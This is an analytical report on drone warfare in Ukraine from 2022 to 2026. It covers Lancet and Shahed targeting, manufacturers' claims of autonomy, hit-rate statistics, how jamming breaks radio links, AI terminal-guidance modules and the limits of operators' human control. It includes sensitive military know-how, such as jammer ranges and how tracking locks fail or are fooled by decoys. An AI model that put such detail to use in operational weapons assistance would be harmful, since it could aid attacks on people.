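Russia began firing Shahed-136s in September 2022. FlightGlobal reported that Conflict Armament Research, a British group that traces weapons, examined wreckage in Ukraine that November and concluded that the drones came from Iran. In July 2023 the group documented the remains of two Geran-2s, a version made in Russia. CNAS classifies Shaheds as a "kamikaze drone or loitering munition", although it too compares them to cruise missiles.

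In the first recorded attack by a Ukrainian FPV drone, in July 2022, the pilot flew it through the doorway of a house. These drones had a range of about ten kilometres and were fast enough to catch a moving vehicle. They were hard to fly, and only 60 to 70 per cent of students passed Ukraine's month-long course.

### From a scout's picture to a strike

Several accounts together give a fairly consistent picture of how Russian forces used a Lancet against, say, a howitzer hidden under trees:

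1. The crew of a reconnaissance drone, often an Orlan-10 or a ZALA 421-16E, sees a shape on its video and decides that it is a howitzer. A person does the classifying.
2. A commander decides whether to attack it, and with which weapon.
3. A two-person crew launches the Lancet from a catapult. The operator either sends it to the howitzer's coordinates or flies it there by hand, sometimes with an Orlan-10 relaying the radio signal.
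4. The pilot finds the howitzer again through the Lancet's own camera, decides that it is the object the scouts reported, and dives.
5. A reconnaissance drone films the impact. Its crew judges the damage, and a commander decides whether to send another Lancet or call in artillery.

The evidence for the second step is the weakest. CNAS describes a Russian command network, Strelets, that sends drone video to a command post and to junior commanders at the same time, and leaders at either level can authorise a strike. But that description concerns artillery, and mainly the better Russian units used Strelets. It is reasonable to infer that Lancet crews worked in a similar way, because Russia typically kept Lancets for priority targets such as artillery and air defences, and somebody must have set those priorities.

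The scout drone's role is better documented. According to Faragasso, Ukraine's general staff observed that Lancets struck while Russian reconnaissance drones were flying nearby. The Kyiv Independent's *How Russia’s homegrown Lancet drone became so feared in Ukraine* (2023) reports that a reconnaissance drone filmed a Lancet apparently destroying a Ukrainian Su-25 jet in October 2023.

The human decisions in this sequence were not independent checks. Ukrainian decoys often fooled Russian crews. If the scouts mistook a wooden decoy for a howitzer, the commander and the pilot both started from that mistake, and the pilot had only a few minutes to notice it.

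FPV teams used a shorter version. They watched from high up with one drone and used a second to confirm that an object was a valid target and pinpoint its position, and a pilot then launched an FPV drone to chase it. Ukrainian units coordinated their fire through Kropyva, a map application for tablets and phones, which let them attack within 30 seconds of receiving a target's coordinates from a drone. A person could therefore approve an attack with little time to think about it.

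Scouts usually found the target first, so Lancet crews mostly used the munition's endurance to fly out and find the target again. They only occasionally used it to search an area for something to attack, which is what the Harpy was designed to do.

### What the Lancet's makers claimed

ZALA advertised the Lancet-3 as more independent than this, "capable of autonomously locating and striking a given target". In November 2022 Sergey Chemezov, head of the state conglomerate Rostec, said that it could scout and attack autonomously. Yet ZALA's group also promoted the live video link and manual control, so its publicity leaves unclear whether the operator or the weapon picks the target.

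Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) had already examined similar claims about ZALA's other loitering munition, the KUB-BLA. In March 2022 *Wired* reported that the KUB could identify targets with artificial intelligence. In CSIS's *Russia Probably Has Not Used AI-Enabled Weapons in Ukraine*, Allen checked the two press releases behind the story. One described software for farming and industry and did not mention the KUB. According to the other, target coordinates were either entered manually or taken from the "payload targeting image", a phrase that could also describe an operator clicking on a video image. Allen concluded that a person had probably chosen the target and the munition had then stayed locked onto it. He warned that stronger claims had been made about the Lancet, whose use in Ukraine had not yet been confirmed when he wrote.

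Ukrainian specialists opened a captured Lancet in March 2023 and found a Jetson TX2, a small computer made by the American company Nvidia that can run image-recognition software. Faragasso writes in his summary that the module lets the drone "autonomously seek and track specific objects", but he later calls the Lancet's AI abilities "purported" and explains how such a module could help a drone identify possible targets and pass them to an operator. The more cautious account fits the evidence, because a processor alone does not show which program it ran.

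The footage most suggestive of autonomous targeting appeared in October 2023. It shows a strike on a Ukrainian rocket launcher near Toretsk, with a box around the launcher and a message that the target is locked. The Kyiv Independent took this to imply that the munition had found and engaged the target by itself. Defence Blog's *Ukraine raises concerns over AI-powered “Lancet” drone* describes the operator holding the launcher inside a large frame earlier in the video, before the lock appears, which suggests terminal guidance at most.

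Russian channels attributed the strike to a new model, Izdelie-53. Its chief designer had said on state television that ZALA had tested it in battle "in fully autonomous mode". Defence Blog thought the aircraft in the video was more likely an ordinary Lancet. In November 2023, a spokesman for Ukrainian military intelligence said there was no evidence of mass use of the new model.

Even the lock may not have worked well. SOFX reported that in one incident it slid from a vehicle to a pile of debris. By February 2024 the box and the message had disappeared from newly posted videos, and the journalist David Hambling inferred that Russia had withdrawn the software. In Breaking Defense's *The revolution that wasn't*, three specialists said this was plausible, although nobody could confirm it without Russian documents or the code. While the box still appeared, the software may only have highlighted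 the target for the pilot.

Russia's staffing of the Lancet suggests that the weapon had limited autonomy. Russia's most skilled drone pilots reportedly flew it, and ZALA's training centre reportedly digitised the whole map of Ukraine to teach operators. Much of that effort would have been unnecessary if the munition had reliably found its own targets. In March 2026, Ukrainian military intelligence still described the Lancet as guided by an operator in real time, while Russia tried to add elements of autonomous targeting, according to ArmyInform's *Ukraine’s Military Intelligence Releases Detailed Information on Russian Loitering Munitions* (2026). The agency was arguing for tighter sanctions on electronics, so it had little reason to play down the weapon's AI.

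### How many Lancets, and how often they hit

Public counts of Lancet strikes rely on videos, most of them from the Russian side. Oryx (2022), a website that records equipment losses from images, kept a list of Lancet and KUB strikes until early March 2023. LostArmour, which Shephard Media's *Russia reaches new monthly record for Lancet use in Ukraine* identifies as pro-Russian, counted for longer. Isegoria's blog post *The Lancet loitering munition is a standout success for Russia* gives LostArmour's October 2023 figures. Army Recognition and www1.ru's *Lancet kamikaze drones successfully hit targets in 77% of cases* (2025) give its totals from about January 2025.

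| Count | Recorded strikes | Hits | Misses | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oryx, to early March 2023 | 160 | 113 | 41 | 6 hits on decoys |
| LostArmour, to 3 October 2023 | 667 | 565 | 48 | 52 unknown, 2 unexplained |
| LostArmour, to about January 2025 | 2,806 | 2,182 | 207 (the remainder) | 417 not observed |

Excluding decoys, Oryx's list shows Russia's Lancets hitting 110 of 143 recorded targets and its KUBs hitting three of ten. The KUB has no camera guidance for the final approach, so fewer of its hits may have been posted online, but CNAS also judged its performance disappointing. Oryx stopped adding misses at some point, so its list overstates the hit rates of both weapons.

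Among strikes with a known result, the hit rate in LostArmour's data hardly changed between the two dates, at 92 and 91 per cent. Among all strikes, it fell from 85 to 78 per cent because a larger share had unknown outcomes.

All these rates are probably too high because, as CNAS warns, posted videos are not a representative sample of attempts. A Lancet that gunners shoot down on the way may leave no strike video. Yuriy Sak, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, told Reuters that Ukrainian forces were shooting down "at least one or two" every day. Sak had reasons to sound confident, but if that rate had held for a year and none of the losses were among the 667 videos, there would have been 365 to 730 more failures, and the October hit rate would drop to between 40 and 55 per cent.

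A hit often left the target repairable. LostArmour classed 738 targets as destroyed, about a quarter of the recorded strikes. At $35,000 a munition, the cost was roughly $45,000 for each recorded hit and $133,000 for each target destroyed. These figures exclude the scout drone, the crews and the unrecorded failures.

Production figures deserve even more suspicion. In the summer of 2023, Russian propagandists claimed that ZALA could increase output fiftyfold. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Strikes May Have Hindered Lancet Drone Production* reports that LostArmour's counts then fell. Recorded use later recovered and reached a new monthly high in May 2024.

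The targets were mostly military by nature. Of the 113 hits on Oryx's list, 53 were on artillery or rocket launchers and 20 on air-defence launchers or radars. The list also includes a Lada car and two SUVs. An essay published by the ICRC (2023) says more generally that the Lancet can attack objects that may not be military by nature. Oryx left out strikes on infantry and buildings, so its list cannot show how often crews attacked people.

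### FPV drones, Shaheds and the wounded

Estimates of the success rate of FPV drones differ by as much as a factor of five. Ukrainian operators told interviewers in 2023 that about half of their drones hit. Watling and Reynolds (2025), in *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War*, studied the fighting of 2024 for the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank. The Economist's *Engines of war* gives the institute's estimate that 60 to 80 per cent failed to reach their targets, and that most of those that reached them failed to destroy armoured vehicles. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* gives the lowest figure, a success rate of 10 to 20 per cent with eight or nine drones for each target.

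Some of this difference is real, since heavier jamming brought down more drones as the war went on. The sources also had different interests. Operators were defending a cheap weapon that they had made work. CSIS interviewed officers and manufacturers, and some of those manufacturers sell automatic guidance, so they benefit when manual flying looks worse. The middle estimate is the safest for 2024, but 2023 has no equally good estimate. Even on the lowest estimate, nine drones at $700 each cost $6,300, far less than one Lancet.

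CNAS used Ukrainian government reports compiled by the analyst Konrad Muzyka to count more than 1,600 Shaheds and 1,651 missiles between 11 September 2022 and 30 August 2023. Ukraine reported shooting down 1,570 of the Shaheds. The implied interception rate of 98 per cent is unreliable because Ukraine did not consistently publish how many Shaheds Russia had launched. Drones that got through are therefore more likely to be missing from the total than drones that were shot down.

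The best casualty figure comes from Roman Kusiv, the medical commander for Ukraine's eastern and southern fronts, who told The Economist that drones caused a quarter of injuries at the end of 2023 and later more than half. An army's medical service is well placed to know what wounded its soldiers, but it also has an interest in how outsiders see the war. The figure excludes deaths. It also presumably includes injuries from reusable quadcopters that drop grenades, so loitering munitions and FPV drones probably caused less than a quarter of injuries in 2023.

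### Why a Shahed raises a question of distinction

A basic Shahed only navigates to the coordinates it has been given, using satellite navigation with an inertial system as a backup. Because the person who set the coordinates chose the target, neither the American definition of an autonomous weapon nor the ICRC's covers the weapon.

Russia sent Shaheds against Ukraine's electricity grid and other infrastructure. The legal problem in these attacks lies with the planners. A power station is not military by nature, so before launch they have to establish that it is a lawful target and weigh the harm to civilians who depend on the power. A drone that only follows coordinates cannot detect changes at the target after launch, such as the arrival of a repair crew.

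Russia's tactics make this harder. CNAS found that Russia often launched Shaheds to use up Ukraine's air-defence missiles or reveal where its launchers were, and did not necessarily expect the scouting drones to reach their targets. These drones still carried warheads, and CNAS adds that a Shahed that misses can do serious damage because many fly into civilian areas. Planners have the same duties even when they think a drone may well be lost.

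A Shahed may hit a block of flats because its planners chose the building or had the wrong coordinates for something nearby, because jamming pushed the drone off course, or because gunners damaged it and it fell there. Investigators need to know which of these happened before they can say who, if anyone, broke the law. All four can happen without software that selects targets, so investigators would need other evidence before suspecting that software chose the building, such as a camera and a computer able to recognise targets. Ukrainian military intelligence later reported finding an AI module of this kind in one series of the Geran-2.

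## Jamming and automatic guidance to a chosen target, 2023 to 2026

An FPV pilot depends on radio to receive video from the drone and send steering commands to it. Losing either signal during the dive often means losing the drone. As both armies put jammers around the most valuable targets, Ukrainian developers turned to terminal guidance, in which a person chooses the target and the drone finishes the attack without the pilot. At least one company, Twist Robotics, had tested an algorithm for this before the summer of 2023, according to Trench Art, a newsletter by the journalist David Axe.

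### Why the link fails close to the target

A jammer broadcasts noise on the frequencies that a drone and its pilot use. It works if the noise drowns out the signal at the receiver, which is much easier from nearby because radio power in open air falls with the square of the distance. Suppose a pilot is ten kilometres from a tank that carries a jammer. As the drone closes from 1,000 metres to 200 metres from the tank, the jammer's noise at the drone's antenna becomes 25 times stronger, while the pilot's signal weakens by only about a sixth.

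According to CSIS, Russia uses portable jammers to protect a radius of 200 to 300 metres around a valuable object, and larger equipment with powerful generators to cover much wider areas. A drone flying at 25 metres a second covers the last 250 metres in ten seconds, so a pilot who loses control at that distance has hardly any time to recover it. Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi, who commanded Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, said Ukraine's own jammers also frequently interfered with its drones. The trade site Unmanned Airspace reports that the Royal United Services Institute found short-range jammers had become ordinary equipment on Russian vehicles and fighting positions, along with netting and bar armour.

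Terrain can break the link between an FPV drone and its pilot even without jamming. The frequencies these drones use do not bend far around obstacles, so the drone and the pilot's antenna need a fairly clear line between them. Pilots can keep that line open by flying high, but they must descend to hit a target on the ground, and the picture tends to break up as the drone drops behind trees or buildings. At long range, the curve of the Earth also blocks the signal. Over flat ground, with the pilot's antenna five metres up, a drone 30 kilometres away drops below the radio horizon at a height of about 25 metres.

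Even a working link can be slow. CSIS reports delays of two to three seconds, so a pilot aiming at a truck travelling at 50 kilometres an hour would be steering towards a point 28 to 42 metres behind it.

Operators told CSIS that missions with small, cheap FPV drones usually succeed 10 to 15 per cent of the time, and that even highly skilled pilots typically manage only 30 to 50 per cent. *Modeling the Lethality of Small Attack Drones and Loitering Munitions* (2026), an article in *Small Wars Journal*, gives 20 to 50 per cent as the usual range in Ukrainian sources. It also reports data from Ukrainian special operators showing that heavily protected armoured vehicles took an average of 10 to 15 FPV drones each to disable.

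These figures include failures of every kind, and none isolates jamming. Jajcay (2025), in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, drew on six months with a Ukrainian FPV team in the Donbas. Jamming was one of his main complaints, but Jalopnik's *Why Cheap FPV Drones Aren't The Future Of Airpower* summarises others, including frequent part failures and signals lost behind a single big tree. Jamming clearly brought down a great many drones, but the fraction of losses it caused is much less certain.

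### From the lock to the impact

The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law showed CSIS how its terminal guidance works. The pilot flew by video until a moving truck appeared in a magnified part of the picture, then flipped a switch. A red square appeared around the truck, and the onboard computer took over. One algorithm followed the truck, another flew the drone, and a neural network kept updating the truck's outline as it moved.

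The simplest tracking software follows an object by comparing pictures. It stores the patch of image the pilot marked, searches each new frame near the old position for the area that most resembles that patch, and moves the tracking square there. If the square drifts left of where it should be, the drone turns left. The software repeats this many times a second and updates the stored patch as the object turns and appears larger. All the processing happens on board, so the attack can continue when the radio link fails.

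A lock can also slip because the software keeps refreshing its patch. If the truck passes behind a tree or close to a similar truck, the software may match the wrong object, store it as the new patch and follow it from there. The Lancet lock that slid from a vehicle to a pile of debris may have failed this way. A pilot with live video can notice the square jump and take back control, but can't correct the error once the link is lost.

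Another system, the VGI-9, deals separately with jamming on the way to the target. Drone makers described it to CSIS as one of the most widely used systems. The pilot enters a PIN before the mission, and the screen shows how badly noise is affecting the link. If the noise gets too bad, the pilot switches on a cruise control that holds height, speed and direction until the drone has crossed the jammed area. The drone has no target at that stage, so the pilot then searches by video, confirms a target and locks on. If the link lasts through the dive, the pilot can still shift the point of impact with small movements of the stick, for example towards a tank's thinner armour.

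### Following, recognising and navigating

People call all sorts of drone software "AI", which hides large differences in what the software decides. *The battlefield AI revolution is not here yet*, from the Institute for the Study of War (ISW) in Washington, separates narrow, predictable tasks such as target locking and navigation without GPS from more demanding forms of AI. Separating three functions helps clarify who chooses the target.

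| Function | What the software compares | Who chooses the target | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a patch of image | Each new frame with the patch a person marked | The person who marked it | The lock slips to a neighbour or the background |
| Recognising a class of object | The picture with learned examples of tanks, trucks or people | A person, if the drone waits for approval; otherwise the machine | It misses a real target or accepts a false one |
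| Visual navigation | The ground below with a stored map, or with the previous frame | Whoever set the destination | It misjudges the drone's own position |

Software can follow a patch of an image without any information about what the object is. C. J. Chivers describes an example in *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (The New York Times, 2025). A test pilot for the Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics pointed his unarmed drone's camera at the van he was sitting in, and the cursor briefly showed that he could lock on to himself.

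Recognition software works from a target profile. According to CSIS, software from the Ukrainian company ZIR System can label infantry, civilian cars, minivans, trucks, artillery, armoured vehicles and tanks, and lock on to them from a kilometre away. A pilot can use these labels as suggestions, but if the program attacks a match without waiting for the pilot, it is selecting targets autonomously.

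Visual navigation replaces satellite positioning, which jamming also disrupts. The American company Vermeer makes a box, weighing about a pound, that works out its position by comparing the view from two cameras with stored three-dimensional maps. Chivers writes that nobody can jam it because it neither sends nor receives a signal. Molfar Intelligence Institute, a Ukrainian research group, and the technology publication AIN point out in *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* ("Russia's autonomous long-range weapons") that American Tomahawk missiles were already navigating by matching pictures of the ground in the 1980s. The image-matching equipment on Russia's Kh-101 cruise missile weighs about 20 kilograms. A newer Russian module, used on the Geran-4 and Geran-5, runs on a computer the size of a credit card.

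A drone that navigates visually to fixed coordinates automates no more of the targeting than a basic Shahed does. Molfar and AIN add that similarly cheap computers can follow an object an operator has picked, while more advanced classification uses more expensive boards. That difference in hardware may not last. The Fourth Law told CSIS that it was already running recognition networks efficiently on very inexpensive parts.

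### Twenty seconds without an abort

Suppose a pilot locks a drone on to a parked truck 500 metres away, and the link fails just after the lock. Flying at 25 metres a second, the drone will hit the truck 20 seconds later, and nobody can call it off in that time.

A person can walk nearly 30 metres in that time, far enough to come out of a house and reach the truck. The soldiers in the truck could climb out with their hands up, or an ambulance could pull in alongside. If the truck is driving directly away at 50 kilometres an hour, the drone gains only 11 metres on it each second, so the chase lasts 45 seconds and ends more than 600 metres up the road, possibly in a village. Patch-following software would detect none of these changes unless they disturbed the image of the truck.

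Makers have been extending the distance at which a pilot can lock on, which also lengthens the time the drone flies without a pilot. NORDA's first modules could guide a drone over the last 400 metres of an attack. By the summer of 2025 its modules could do so over 2,000 metres, which takes 80 seconds at 25 metres per second. Locking on earlier gives more protection from jamming, but the pilot has to identify the target from farther away, and the scene has more time to change before the drone arrives.

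Attackers have always had weapons they could not recall. An artillery shell can be in the air for longer than 20 seconds, and this does not make artillery unlawful. But a shell lands near the place its crew aimed at, so the crew can consider beforehand who might be there. A drone locked onto a vehicle follows it wherever it goes. If the vehicle drives off, the drone has an advantage, because a shell would still hit the parking place and anyone who had since arrived. A fair comparison also includes ordinary FPV drones, which come down armed in a spot nobody chose when they lose their link.

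Twenty seconds is the worst case for a 500-metre attack on a parked truck. In NORDA's demonstration the link held, and the pilot twice took back control just before the drone reached the car it was chasing. The makers' hit rates do not show how often the link survives in combat after the lock, which would be a better indication of human control.

### The Fourth Law's modules

Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who co-founded the pet-camera company Petcube, founded The Fourth Law in Kyiv in 2023. Its TFL-1 module, a camera combined with a small computer, replaces an FPV drone's front camera. CSIS puts its cost at $50 to $100. In Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian developer of AI systems for FPV drones attracts funding* (2025), the company says the module flies the last 500 metres and adds 10 to 20 per cent to a drone's price.

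Colonel Ruslan Shevchuk, commander of Ukraine's 58th Brigade, told the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua that his pilots had used the TFL-1 since March 2025 and called it "a system that really works". UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming* reported that about 20 brigades were using it. By July 2026 use had grown to dozens of units, according to the news site DroneXL (2026).

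In September 2025 the drone maker Vyriy began mass production of an FPV drone with the module built in, priced at 18,500 hryvnias, or about $448. Ukrainska Pravda's *Two Ukrainian companies launch mass production of autonomous drones* (2025) adds that soldiers would earn extra points for each confirmed strike with the module, to spend on equipment in a government-backed marketplace. The state was encouraging units to use terminal guidance as well as letting them buy it. The bonus also gave crews a reason to credit the module with hits they might have made by hand.

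The Fourth Law's own drone, the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, costs 20,500 hryvnias ($480). Ukraine's Arms Monitor lists a range of up to 30 kilometres, a top speed of 80 kilometres an hour and the ability to fly the last 500 to 1,000 metres without a link. The version with a thermal camera for night flying costs 48,000 hryvnias, according to razomua.media's *FPV at the price of a smartphone*. Night flying therefore adds far more to the price than terminal guidance does. The daytime version is well within the normal price range for an FPV drone.

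### Underdog and the Bumblebee

NORDA's module, called Underdog, also fits on other companies' drones. By the end of 2025, NORDA had supplied more than 50,000 of the modules to front-line units. Chivers watched the demonstration in western Ukraine, where the driver of an SUV tried for half an hour to evade the drone and failed. He notes that the test was easy because the car moved slowly, in daylight, through open fields with no other traffic, and the drone never lost sight of it.

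The Bumblebee is a complete quadcopter from a venture led by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. Its software puts green squares around possible targets in the video, such as soldiers, bunkers and vehicles, often before the pilot has noticed them, but a person has to designate each target. The drone hops between radio frequencies to avoid jamming and estimates its own movement from camera images and motion sensors. Pilots can also control it over the internet. In the summer of 2025, while Schmidt was visiting Kyiv, a team there hit a Russian van roughly 300 miles away with a Bumblebee that a ground crew had launched outside Kharkiv.

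Ukrainian brigades began combat trials of the Bumblebee in the winter of 2024–25. One pilot flew the drone near Kupiansk in December, and in January a Bumblebee stopped a moving supply truck. In April, two Bumblebees attacked an armoured vehicle that carried a jammer and was covered in anti-drone protection. The first hit did not stop the vehicle, but the second did. By that spring, the manufacturer claimed more than 1,000 combat flights in its sales pamphlet.

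Chivers describes a later attack on warehouses at Borysivka, an occupied village near the Russian border, where a surveillance drone had found signs of a Russian drone team. Jamming had defeated two attempts with ordinary FPV drones. A pilot called Lipa and his navigator, Bober, then flew a Bumblebee over the site, compared the video with a digital map and agreed on a building. Lipa locked on and flipped a switch. The drone lost its link on the way down, and the two men could no longer stop it, but it still hit the wall. They saw the impact through a second drone's camera. It is unclear whether the strike hurt anyone inside.

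The Bumblebee had no night camera, so it could be used only in daytime. Aleksandr Lyubimov, who organises combat-drone exhibitions in Russia and analysed the design, thought it was poorly protected against weather and full of "childhood flaws". He still concluded that no effective countermeasure existed or was likely soon. Serhii, a pilot and chief technical consultant in Ukraine's Khartia Brigade, had tried 15 drones with similar guidance in the field and thought the Bumblebee was the best, though he was not a neutral tester because his brigade worked closely with its developers.

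### Who measured the hit rates

| Drone or module | Without the software | With the software | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPV drones in general | 10–20% | 70–80% | Ukrainian military and company interviewees, reported by CSIS |
| TFL-1, claimed gain | No rate given | 2 to 4 times the effectiveness | The Fourth Law, reported by DroneXL |
| TFL-1, first trial | No comparison given | 10 hits in 10 launches | Test data reported by Le Monde, according to RBC-Ukraine |
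| Lupynis-10-TFL-1 | No rate given | About 80% | Combat use, according to Ukraine's Arms Monitor |
| Bumblebee | No rate given | Over 70% | Sales pamphlet seen by Chivers |

None of these figures comes from a trial in which the same crews attacked similar targets under similar jamming with and without the software. The Fourth Law's own claims vary. Startup Reporter's *Ukrainian Defence Tech Startup The Fourth Law Raises Funding* repeats a company announcement of two to five times the success rate. CSIS says that guidance makes strikes three to four times as likely to succeed, but the midpoints of its own ranges are 15 per cent without guidance and 75 per cent with it, a fivefold increase.

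Ten hits in ten launches is weak evidence that a weapon is nearly perfect. A drone that hit only three times in four would hit all ten targets in about one of every 18 sets of ten launches. Crews may also choose easier targets when they are trying out new equipment.

The combat rates of 70 to 80 per cent look high for a different reason. Terminal guidance can help only drones that get far enough to lock on. It doesn't prevent motor faults, and it offers little protection from gunfire on the way. If such losses are as common as Jajcay found, it would be hard for 80 per cent of all launches to succeed. Some of the figures probably count only attacks that reached a lock, or come from unusually good units. A hit also doesn't always disable the target. In its illustrative model, *Modeling the Lethality of Small Attack Drones and Loitering Munitions* assumes that 72 per cent of FPV drones would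 hit ordinary armoured vehicles in an undefended area but only half would disable them.

The evidence that terminal guidance helps against jamming is much stronger than the evidence for any particular percentage increase in hits. At Borysivka it succeeded where two manually flown drones had failed. Russian analysts, who had no reason to promote a Ukrainian weapon, also reported that it helps against jamming. Armies don't need a precise figure before buying, because the software is cheap. If it adds 20 per cent to the cost of a drone, it pays for itself once hits rise by more than 20 per cent, a small fraction of the improvement its makers claim.

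### Missed targets and decoys

A captain who brings new technology into the Khartia Brigade told Chivers that AI-enhanced weapons tend to be brittle and less accurate than weapons under skilled human control. AI guidance can still raise overall hit rates, because it only has to do better than an average pilot who has lost the video feed. A good pilot with a clear picture can aim at a tank's weak spot, whereas CSIS found that current systems would probably hit a tank or trench within a "reasonable impact radius", but not necessarily at its most vulnerable point.

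Image quality limits how reliably a drone can lock onto a target. A programmer with Ukraine's National Guard, known as "Jack", said in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* that reliability drops quickly when the target fills only a few pixels. Better cameras help, but crews expect to lose the drones that carry them.

Decoys affect patch-following and recognition software differently. If a pilot mistakenly marks a wooden howitzer, patch-following software will steer the drone to it, and a better lock only makes the drone more likely to hit the decoy. Recognition software could in principle catch the pilot's error, though CSIS lists decoys both among the problems that AI can solve and among those that confuse it.

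An officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces told Euromaidan Press that in trials at the front, the guidance software often missed things a sharp-eyed pilot would have seen, even though developers had plenty of footage of Russian tanks to train it on. After Ukraine's drone attacks on Russian airbases in Operation Spiderweb, Russia put tyres and different coats of paint on its aircraft to make them match stored images less well.

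Merlin Hipp, founder of the German company Lancelot Systems, said the company's model could identify Russian targets with more than 80 per cent certainty. In his demonstration on a computer, the percentages appeared above pictures of vehicles. These are the model's confidence scores, which are weak evidence of how often a drone would find the right vehicle in combat.

Molfar and AIN argue that even a 25 per cent error rate would hardly matter to an attacker with enough cheap drones. That may be true when the error is wasting a drone on a decoy, but if the error is hitting a civilian van, using more drones means more wrongful strikes.

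### Fibre-optic drones and the claim that autonomy is unavoidable

Many accounts treat autonomy as the natural result of jamming, including Valle's (2026) Norwegian article *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* ("Jamming forces AI drones forward in Ukraine"). Valle also writes that people still fly the drones manually towards the target, and that full autonomy may be technically possible but is hardly desirable militarily. So even if jamming forces armies to automate something, it need not force them to automate the choice of target.

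With fibre-optic drones, an army can sometimes avoid automating even the last stretch of the flight. The drone unwinds a thin glass cable as it flies, and video and commands travel through the cable instead of over the radio. Radio noise therefore doesn't affect them, and the pilot keeps the picture when the drone drops behind a hill. In the parked truck example, the pilot could watch for the whole 20 seconds and turn the drone away if an ambulance arrived. Russia has produced these drones on a large scale, according to Euromaidan Press.

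The cable has drawbacks. The drone has to carry the whole spool, so every extra kilometre of reach leaves less weight for explosives or batteries. Branches, wires, wreckage or a sharp turn can snag or cut the fibre, and if it breaks, the pilot loses control of the drone, just as with a jammed radio. Enemy soldiers may also be able to follow the fibre back towards the launch site. Even long cables reach only a few tens of kilometres, so they are of little use to the fixed-wing drones that work in a zone about 150 miles deep. These drones began relentlessly attacking Russian supply convoys in the spring of 2026, according to *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026).

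Axe argues that AI guidance has largely solved the jamming problem. He is probably right that it changed what Ukrainian units could attack, but adoption was later and more uneven than "unavoidable" suggests. In 2024 the Ukrainian military began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about half a per cent of the nearly two million drones the country built that year. By 2025 Ukrainian companies were producing 4.5 million FPV drones a year, according to the Australian Army Research Centre, or 90 for every Underdog module NORDA had delivered. Other companies also supplied modules, so the share of drones with AI guidance was higher than that ratio implies, but Chivers found at the end of 2025 that drones under full human control were far more common and caused most of the wounds. Armies could evidently keep using them despite jamming by accepting heavy losses, changing frequencies, relaying the signal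 through other drones or using cable.

Portable Russian jammers reach 200 to 300 metres, and pilots can lock on from 400 to 2,000 metres, so a person can choose the target from outside the jammed area and leave only the approach to software. Jamming creates pressure for autonomous target selection when it cuts the link before anyone has found the target. Molfar and AIN argue that this applies to moving targets far behind the front, which a person can choose only through satellite links or a chain of relays. Without those, they argue, the drone has to search for the target itself. They think this is why Russia is working towards full autonomy.

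Besides resisting jamming, autonomy is attractive because it can shorten training and reduce the number of operators needed. CSIS reports that training used to require extensive flying hours, but that soldiers can learn to use the autonomous functions in 30 minutes to a day. A drone developer in Ukraine's National Guard told Euromaidan Press that autonomy would let one operator control strikes on several targets at once, a large advantage for an army short of soldiers. Drones guided by fibre-optic cable do not reduce the number of pilots needed, because each one requires a pilot's full attention until it hits.

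## What operators could see, judge and stop, 2022 to 2026

If the link to the drone holds until impact, the pilot formally makes every decision in the attack. How well the pilot can decide depends on the video picture, knowledge of the area, time, workload and training, and on whether the drone can still be stopped. Armies publish many strike videos but very little about these conditions, so much of the research on loitering munition operators draws on studies of other machines.

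*Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas 2022), written for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), examined the screens and controls that connect operators to weapons. It drew on published research, interviews with eight experts and several examples from automated vehicles. SIPRI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun 2025) compared autonomous weapons with software that helps people choose targets. It was based on earlier SIPRI research, a literature review and consultations with selected experts. Both studies help identify what can go wrong, but neither measured how often drone crews in Ukraine made mistakes.

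UNIDIR's *Table-Top Exercises on the Human Element and Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2023) describes regional exercises that used different scenarios to explore how human control changes as weapons gain autonomy. Such exercises can reveal disagreements about what control requires, but participants do not have to cope with fatigue, jamming or enemy fire.

### What the camera shows

The best evidence on image quality comes from investigations of harm to civilians. For *Deadly Drones* (2025), the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine analysed 3,030 civilian casualties, including 395 deaths, from short-range drones between February 2022 and April 2025. It also reviewed more than 100 videos from Russian drones in Kherson region. Most short-range drones in use had cameras with a live feed, some had infrared cameras, and a few had no camera. The picture was often good enough for an operator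 to drop a munition through the windscreen of a fast-moving car or the roof vent of a bus.

Posted videos probably make operators' feeds look clearer than they usually are. Units choose which footage to release, and a feed that breaks up before impact is less useful as propaganda. The videos are better evidence of what an operator saw in a particular attack than of average image quality.

Even a sharp image may not show whether somebody is a soldier. Men made up about two-thirds of civilian drone casualties, compared with 50 to 55 per cent for other weapons in Kherson region. The Monitoring Mission suggests that operators may have assumed, without checking, that men were soldiers. Its figures for different settings partly support this. Men were 72 per cent of casualties among people on foot, bicycles or mopeds, whom an operator could pick out, but only 42 per cent on buses, where an operator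 could not choose among the passengers. However, men were also 72 per cent of casualties in private cars, and their higher share could also be because they spent more time outdoors or driving in dangerous places.

### Knowing the surroundings

The standard model of an operator's "situation awareness", as Puscas describes it, has three levels: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. A drone pilot might perceive a van, understand that it is carrying ammunition, and foresee that it will pass a bus stop in ten seconds. A camera helps mainly with perceiving. To understand and project, the pilot needs to know the area. A camera pointed at the van may not show the bus stop, for example.

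The roboticist Noel Sharkey argues that people tend to treat the evidence in front of them as if it were complete. In his example, a man firing a rifle looks like a hostile fighter, but a quick look around might reveal that he is shooting at a wolf that is hunting his goats. *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (Sharkey, 2018), from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, therefore requires a commander or operator to have "full contextual and situational awareness of the target area" when starting an attack.

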